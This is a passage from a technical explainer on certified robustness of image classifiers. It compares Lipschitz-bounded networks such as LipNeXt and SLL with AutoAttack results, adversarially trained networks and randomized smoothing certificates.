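| 1 | 26.7% | 33.9% | 17.9% | 21.5% |

(The certified figures include the correction, but Araujo and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks, so the division is approximate.)

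At radius 36/255, most of the network's errors are ordinary misclassifications. It gets nine images wrong without an attack for every additional image that AutoAttack makes it get wrong. At radius 1, AutoAttack fools it on a third of all test images, so its low certified accuracy there reflects, in large part, real vulnerability to attack.

AutoAttack is a strong attack, and designs of this kind avoid the vanishing gradients that hamper attackers, so most of the images in the fourth column are probably robust but have certificates too small to prove it.

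This can happen even when the Lipschitz bound is exact, because the direction in which the margin falls fastest usually changes on the way to the decision boundary, so no straight path reduces the margin at the maximum rate the whole way.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grew with the radius. The paper's explanations include that the bounds are tight only at small radii and that the attacks may miss the worst case.

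Certificates and attacks together can also show which of two networks is more robust. If one network's certified accuracy at a given radius is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first must be more robust at that radius. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) found that an improved LiResNet passed this test against earlier networks. LipNeXt passes it against the largest SLL network at 36/255, even when trained without generated images, with 73.2% certified accuracy against SLL's 70.3% under attack. LipNeXt is therefore more robust than SLL at this radius, and its higher certified accuracy isn't only due to tighter certificates. Hu and colleagues don't report attacks on LipNeXt, so we don't know how much more robust it is than its certificates guarantee.

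### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training gives no certificates, so a fair comparison has to use accuracy under the same attack, in the same norm and at the same radius. Chiron and colleagues tested both kinds of network with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their adversarially trained network reached 61.9% accuracy, 10.1 points more than their network with a Lipschitz bound of 4. Loose certificates can't explain this gap, because neither figure depends on a certificate. Most of the gap exists without an attack, when the Lipschitz network is already 8.8 points less accurate. The attack lowers the two networks' accuracy by similar amounts, 26.4 points for the Lipschitz network and 25.1 for the adversarially trained one.

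The largest SLL network probably comes closer. Its accuracy under attack falls almost linearly with the radius, from 70.3% at 36/255 to 39.4% at 1, so it would be about 57% at a radius of 0.5. This comparison is only rough, because the architecture and training method are different.

The best adversarially trained networks are probably much more robust than the one in this experiment. Larger networks and training on generated images have brought large gains against ℓ∞ attacks. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a figure of 74% for a network trained on 300 million generated images, but that is also for ℓ∞ attacks, so it isn't comparable with LipNeXt's ℓ2 certificates.

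### Compared with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier, including one with an enormous Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, the prediction is stable up to an ℓ2 radius of

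(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

*Lipschitz Thinking* explains that this is a Lipschitz certificate. After averaging over the noise, Φ⁻¹ of each class's share is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image, however steep the original classifier is. The difference between two classes' values is then 2/σ-Lipschitz, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the formula above. More noise lowers the constant but makes the images harder to recognise.

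The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "frog", we can be 99.9% confident only that frog's true share is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5, that limits the certified radius to about 1.23. Certifying a larger radius takes more copies, and Hu and colleagues say the method usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. Because this is so much computation, most studies test at most 1,000 images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its certificate has no built-in chance of error.

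Smoothing can make up for this with higher accuracy because it can use any network as its underlying classifier. At radius 1 on ImageNet, where smoothing is usually evaluated, Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt's 22.4% certified accuracy only with LiResNet's, so their results show progress among Lipschitz networks but don't establish an advantage over smoothing.

Smoothing certificates can also be too small. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applied smoothing to a LiResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that certified accuracy was well below accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack. The gap narrowed when the certificate took the network's own Lipschitz bound into account, so part of it came from the standard certificate not using that bound. The paper treats its improved figures as approximations, not guarantees, and notes that the attack should ideally have targeted the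 smoothed classifier directly.
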